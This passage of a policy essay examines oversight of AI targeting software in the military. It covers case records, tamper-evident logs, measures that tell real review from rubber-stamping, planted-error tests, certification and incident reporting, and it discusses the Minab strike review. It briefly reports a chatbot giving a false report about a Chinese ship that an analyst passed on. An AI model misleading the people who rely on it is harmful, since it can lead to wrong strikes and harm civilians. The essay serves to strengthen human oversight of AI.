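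That case is about speed. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's argument that national security is at stake in how quickly the military adopts AI. If a rival can find and strike a launcher in minutes, a force that needs hours may lose its own launchers first. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, agrees that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but concludes that they should redesign it. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must stay with people. One candidate is whether forces should make a strike that the lawyers consider legal, a question that a policy adviser answers in British targeting.

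The objection that safeguards slow decisions is weak against record-keeping, because software can save a record without delaying anyone. A second review adds minutes, which matter when the target is a mobile launcher but seldom when it is a building. The objection is strongest against requiring a senior official to approve each new use in advance. If approval takes six months, troops may have to work with an older model that makes more mistakes, so the delay could reduce safety as well as speed.

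Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, quotes Paul Damchik, a senior Army intelligence adviser, who said that AI had proved its worth in recognising targets but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". If that is right, much of the time saved comes from finding objects faster, and the military can keep most of that saving while people check what a building is used for.

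### What to record for each case

Schiff's bill would require records of target data, the system's logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. According to Just Security, the Senate bills give little guidance on which information to keep. The proposed record below uses invented details for the suspected weapons store from the earlier example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | "Weapons store, 91 percent", with a copy of the screen the reviewer saw |
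| Software | Name, version and settings of each model, and the exact question put to any chatbot |
| Inputs and dates | Database label based on an image from eleven years ago; informant's visit eight months ago; drone image from four days ago |
| Warnings | "Image behind this label has expired", displayed at 09.12 |
| Reviewer | Name, and first answer before seeing the score: "cannot tell" |
| Time and work | 19 minutes; opened the drone image and a local directory; could not reach the informant |
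| Reasons | The directory lists a bakery, and the lorries have no markings |
| Decision | Collect more; commander's name; drone due at dawn |
| Waiver | None |
| Outcome | Blank until someone confirms what the building was |

The software can fill in most of this record, so the reviewer types little more than an answer and the reasons for it. It should save the images and documents themselves, because a link to a database entry won't show what the reviewer saw once somebody has corrected the entry. Units need the same record for targets they reject so that they can calculate how often reviewers stopped a sound strike.

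After a bad strike, someone may want to change the record. One protection is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the code of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its code, which no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controlled the whole system could recalculate every code, so a separate command should hold a copy.

Investigators may also want to put the same question to the same model again, which is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn it. Just Security reports that in June 2026 Anthropic removed access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. A military that runs models on its own computers can archive old versions, while one that rents them needs a contract that guarantees access. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also preserve the reasoning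 a model writes out before its answer. This text can help an investigator find the document the model misread, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

### Telling real review from routine approval

A review record can be complete even if the reviewer did not properly scrutinise the AI's recommendation. Just Security cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, often treated its recommendations as though they were human decisions. Auditors can look for this habit in the records using the measures below, although their use for targeting is only a proposal.

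The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. A rate near zero over thousands of cases is suspicious unless the software is almost perfect. But a rate of 2 percent could come from careful reviewers who caught every error of a system that is right 98 percent of the time, or from tired ones who rejected 2 percent of recommendations at random. If a commander sets a quota for overrides, reviewers can meet it by rejecting sound recommendations. Auditors therefore need to sample both approved and rejected recommendations and find out which were correct.

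Review times can be used to identify approvals that were too fast for a real review, since nobody can read five documents in 15 seconds. A long time is weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file, because it may have stayed open over lunch, and a reviewer who knows that auditors check the times can wait before approving. Comparing a reviewer's times on easy and hard cases is more useful. Someone who spends 40 seconds on both a clear file and a contradictory one is probably not reading either.

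#### Planted errors

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags.

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their detection rate is 80 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 67 to 89 percent. If they caught 200 of 250, it would run from about 75 to 84 percent. If a unit's score drops from 40 out of 50 in one quarter to 34 in the next, the reviewers may have become careless, or the drop could be chance.

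Reviewers who reject everything would catch all 50, so auditors must also include sound cases and count how many the reviewers wrongly stop. With both figures and the override rate from normal work, they can estimate how many errors get through. As in the routing formula, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Let f be the share of sound cases they wrongly stop, o the override rate, and e the share of the software's outputs that are wrong. Then

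o = d × e + f × (1 − e), which gives e = (o − f) / (d − f)

If reviewers override 5 percent of outputs, catch 80 percent of errors and wrongly stop 3 percent of sound cases (f), then the error rate e is 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6 percent. About 26 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers miss about five of them. The 80 percent catch rate is based on 40 out of 50 errors, and given the interval around it, the number missed could be from three to ten. The estimate is also sensitive to f. If f is 4 percent instead of 3, the estimated number of wrong outputs falls by half, to about 13.

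A score of 40 out of 50 might mean that reviewers caught all 30 cases with obviously wrong coordinates but only 10 of the 20 in which a former barracks is now a school. The confidence interval for the catch rate on schools runs from about 30 to 70 percent. Auditors should report each kind of case separately and base some of the cases on real failures such as Minab.

A test with many planted errors also overstates how well reviewers catch errors in normal work. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. The participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Errors in a target list are probably rare, so auditors should plant only a few among normal cases. At one in 100, a unit would have to review 5,000 cases to include 50 planted errors, which may take months.

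A planted error that nobody catches must never lead to a strike. Each planted error should have a site number that the strike-planning software rejects, and an auditor should remove the error before target validation. A unit that can't guarantee both safeguards should run the test on a copy of its target list.

### Certifying the software and the team

A certificate should name the software version, the task and the conditions. In an early test that Just Security describes, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped to 30 percent in snow. Even if a later version matched the analysts in clear weather, a certificate that said only "recognising tanks" would mislead a unit deploying to the Arctic.

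Comparing software with people is a sensible standard. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would apply it to autonomous weapons by letting the defence secretary waive a restriction only if the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained operators. The comparison takes a lot of evidence. If software and people both make errors in 2 percent of cases, testers need about 2,400 verified cases from each for an 80 percent chance of showing that the software is no more than one percentage point worse.

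Armed forces already certify crews before they fire live weapons, and they could certify review teams in the same way. A team would work through cases with known answers, some with the software switched off. To pass, it would have to catch errors, approve sound targets and send doubtful ones to the right office. Testing without the software matters because people may lose skills they stop practising. A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the performance of the people who use it. The certificate should expire after a set time, or sooner if several members leave, because the new team has not passed the test.

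The Senate defence bill would require training in questioning and overriding AI, but Just Security points out that none of the proposals describes what effective training involves. The experiments on automation bias suggest that it involves practice with feedback, which instructors can provide by showing reviewers their results on the planted cases.

#### Retesting after a change

Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when changes to a weapon system alter how it operates. Extending this requirement to advisory software would matter more now that the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release. A supplier can also change a model's hidden instructions or safety filters without changing its name, so contracts should require notice of those changes.

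Retesting need not take months. Suppose a unit keeps 1,000 old cases with established answers. The old model got 940 right and the new one gets 950. Overall accuracy has improved, but the new model may have corrected 40 of the old errors and made 30 new ones. Someone should examine all 70 changed answers, which takes about 12 hours at ten minutes each. If most of the 30 new errors are schools labelled as barracks, the unit should keep the old model for that task. The new model may have been trained on the old cases, so the unit also needs some recent ones. The review team needs a shorter retest too, because it has learned to look for the old model's mistakes.

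#### Responsible-AI officers

Somebody has to stop the use of software that fails. Under JSP 936, each main part of Britain's defence organisation has a responsible AI senior officer who answers for whether it follows the policy. An officer in this post needs access to case records and the authority to suspend a system. An officer can do little if they report to the commander who most wants the software, or must oversee hundreds of systems without staff.

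In the United States, Schiff's bill would tie weapons that use AI to the Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible AI plan as they stood on 1 January 2025. Fixing the date would stop later officials from weakening the requirement by rewriting the documents.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

Incident reports let one unit learn from another's mistake. The House defence bill would set up a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the Senate version would create a repository of reports on failures of military AI. Gillibrand's bill would require companies that supply the most advanced models to report stolen models or tampered training data within 72 hours, and serious weaknesses or worrying model behaviour within seven days.

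These categories mostly describe faults in software and security. Just Security finds that few of the Senate bills specifically require reports on civilian harm or on people relying too heavily on AI. In the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, a chatbot made an error and an analyst passed it on. If the company had reported the error, investigators could have examined the model, but they would still have needed a report from the military to learn why nobody checked the answer for so long.

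The ship incident was a near miss, an error that someone caught before it did harm. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes, including near misses, in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A military version could let analysts report to an office outside their chain of command on similar terms.

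The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. It may rise because AI is making more mistakes, because more people are using it, or because staff have begun to trust the reporting system enough to use it. A command that reviews thousands of outputs in a year and reports nothing has probably still had errors. Auditors can check by comparing the reports with the case records, which should show every output that a reviewer stopped at the last moment.

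### How learning stopped after Minab

American forces normally assess a notable strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually does this work.

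Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the military finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, and that these indicated American responsibility. Three anonymous sources said the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage as of early July, more than four months after the strike. They called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

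A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not happen at the same time. One of the sources disagreed, and aviation practice supports that source. After a serious crash, the US Air Force conducts one investigation to prevent another accident and a separate one for legal and disciplinary purposes. The military may have had good reasons to coordinate the two inquiries into Minab, but it did not have to give one up.

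The sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it. Just Security cites a count by the monitoring group Airwars that American and Israeli forces hit 17,000 targets in 40 days. If the pace was even, they hit about 14,000 of those targets after the first week, when there was already evidence that outdated intelligence had contributed to the disaster. Many of those strikes had nothing to do with the faulty database, but any planner who used it needed a warning.

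One source said Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the country's capabilities. The assessment angered the White House, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Nobody has confirmed that this is why the Minab review did not go ahead. But if analysts believe an unwelcome finding could end a career, they have a strong reason to wait for an order before starting a review.

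A fixed rule would make that order unnecessary. The third stage could start automatically within 72 hours of any credible report, including one from outside the military, that a strike hit a school, hospital or home. Stopping it would require a waiver from a named official outside the command that carried out the strike. Analysts should send urgent findings to other units immediately, without naming anyone, while the inquiry into responsibility continues. After Minab, they could have started with a one-sentence warning to planners to get a new image of every building whose label was more than a year old.
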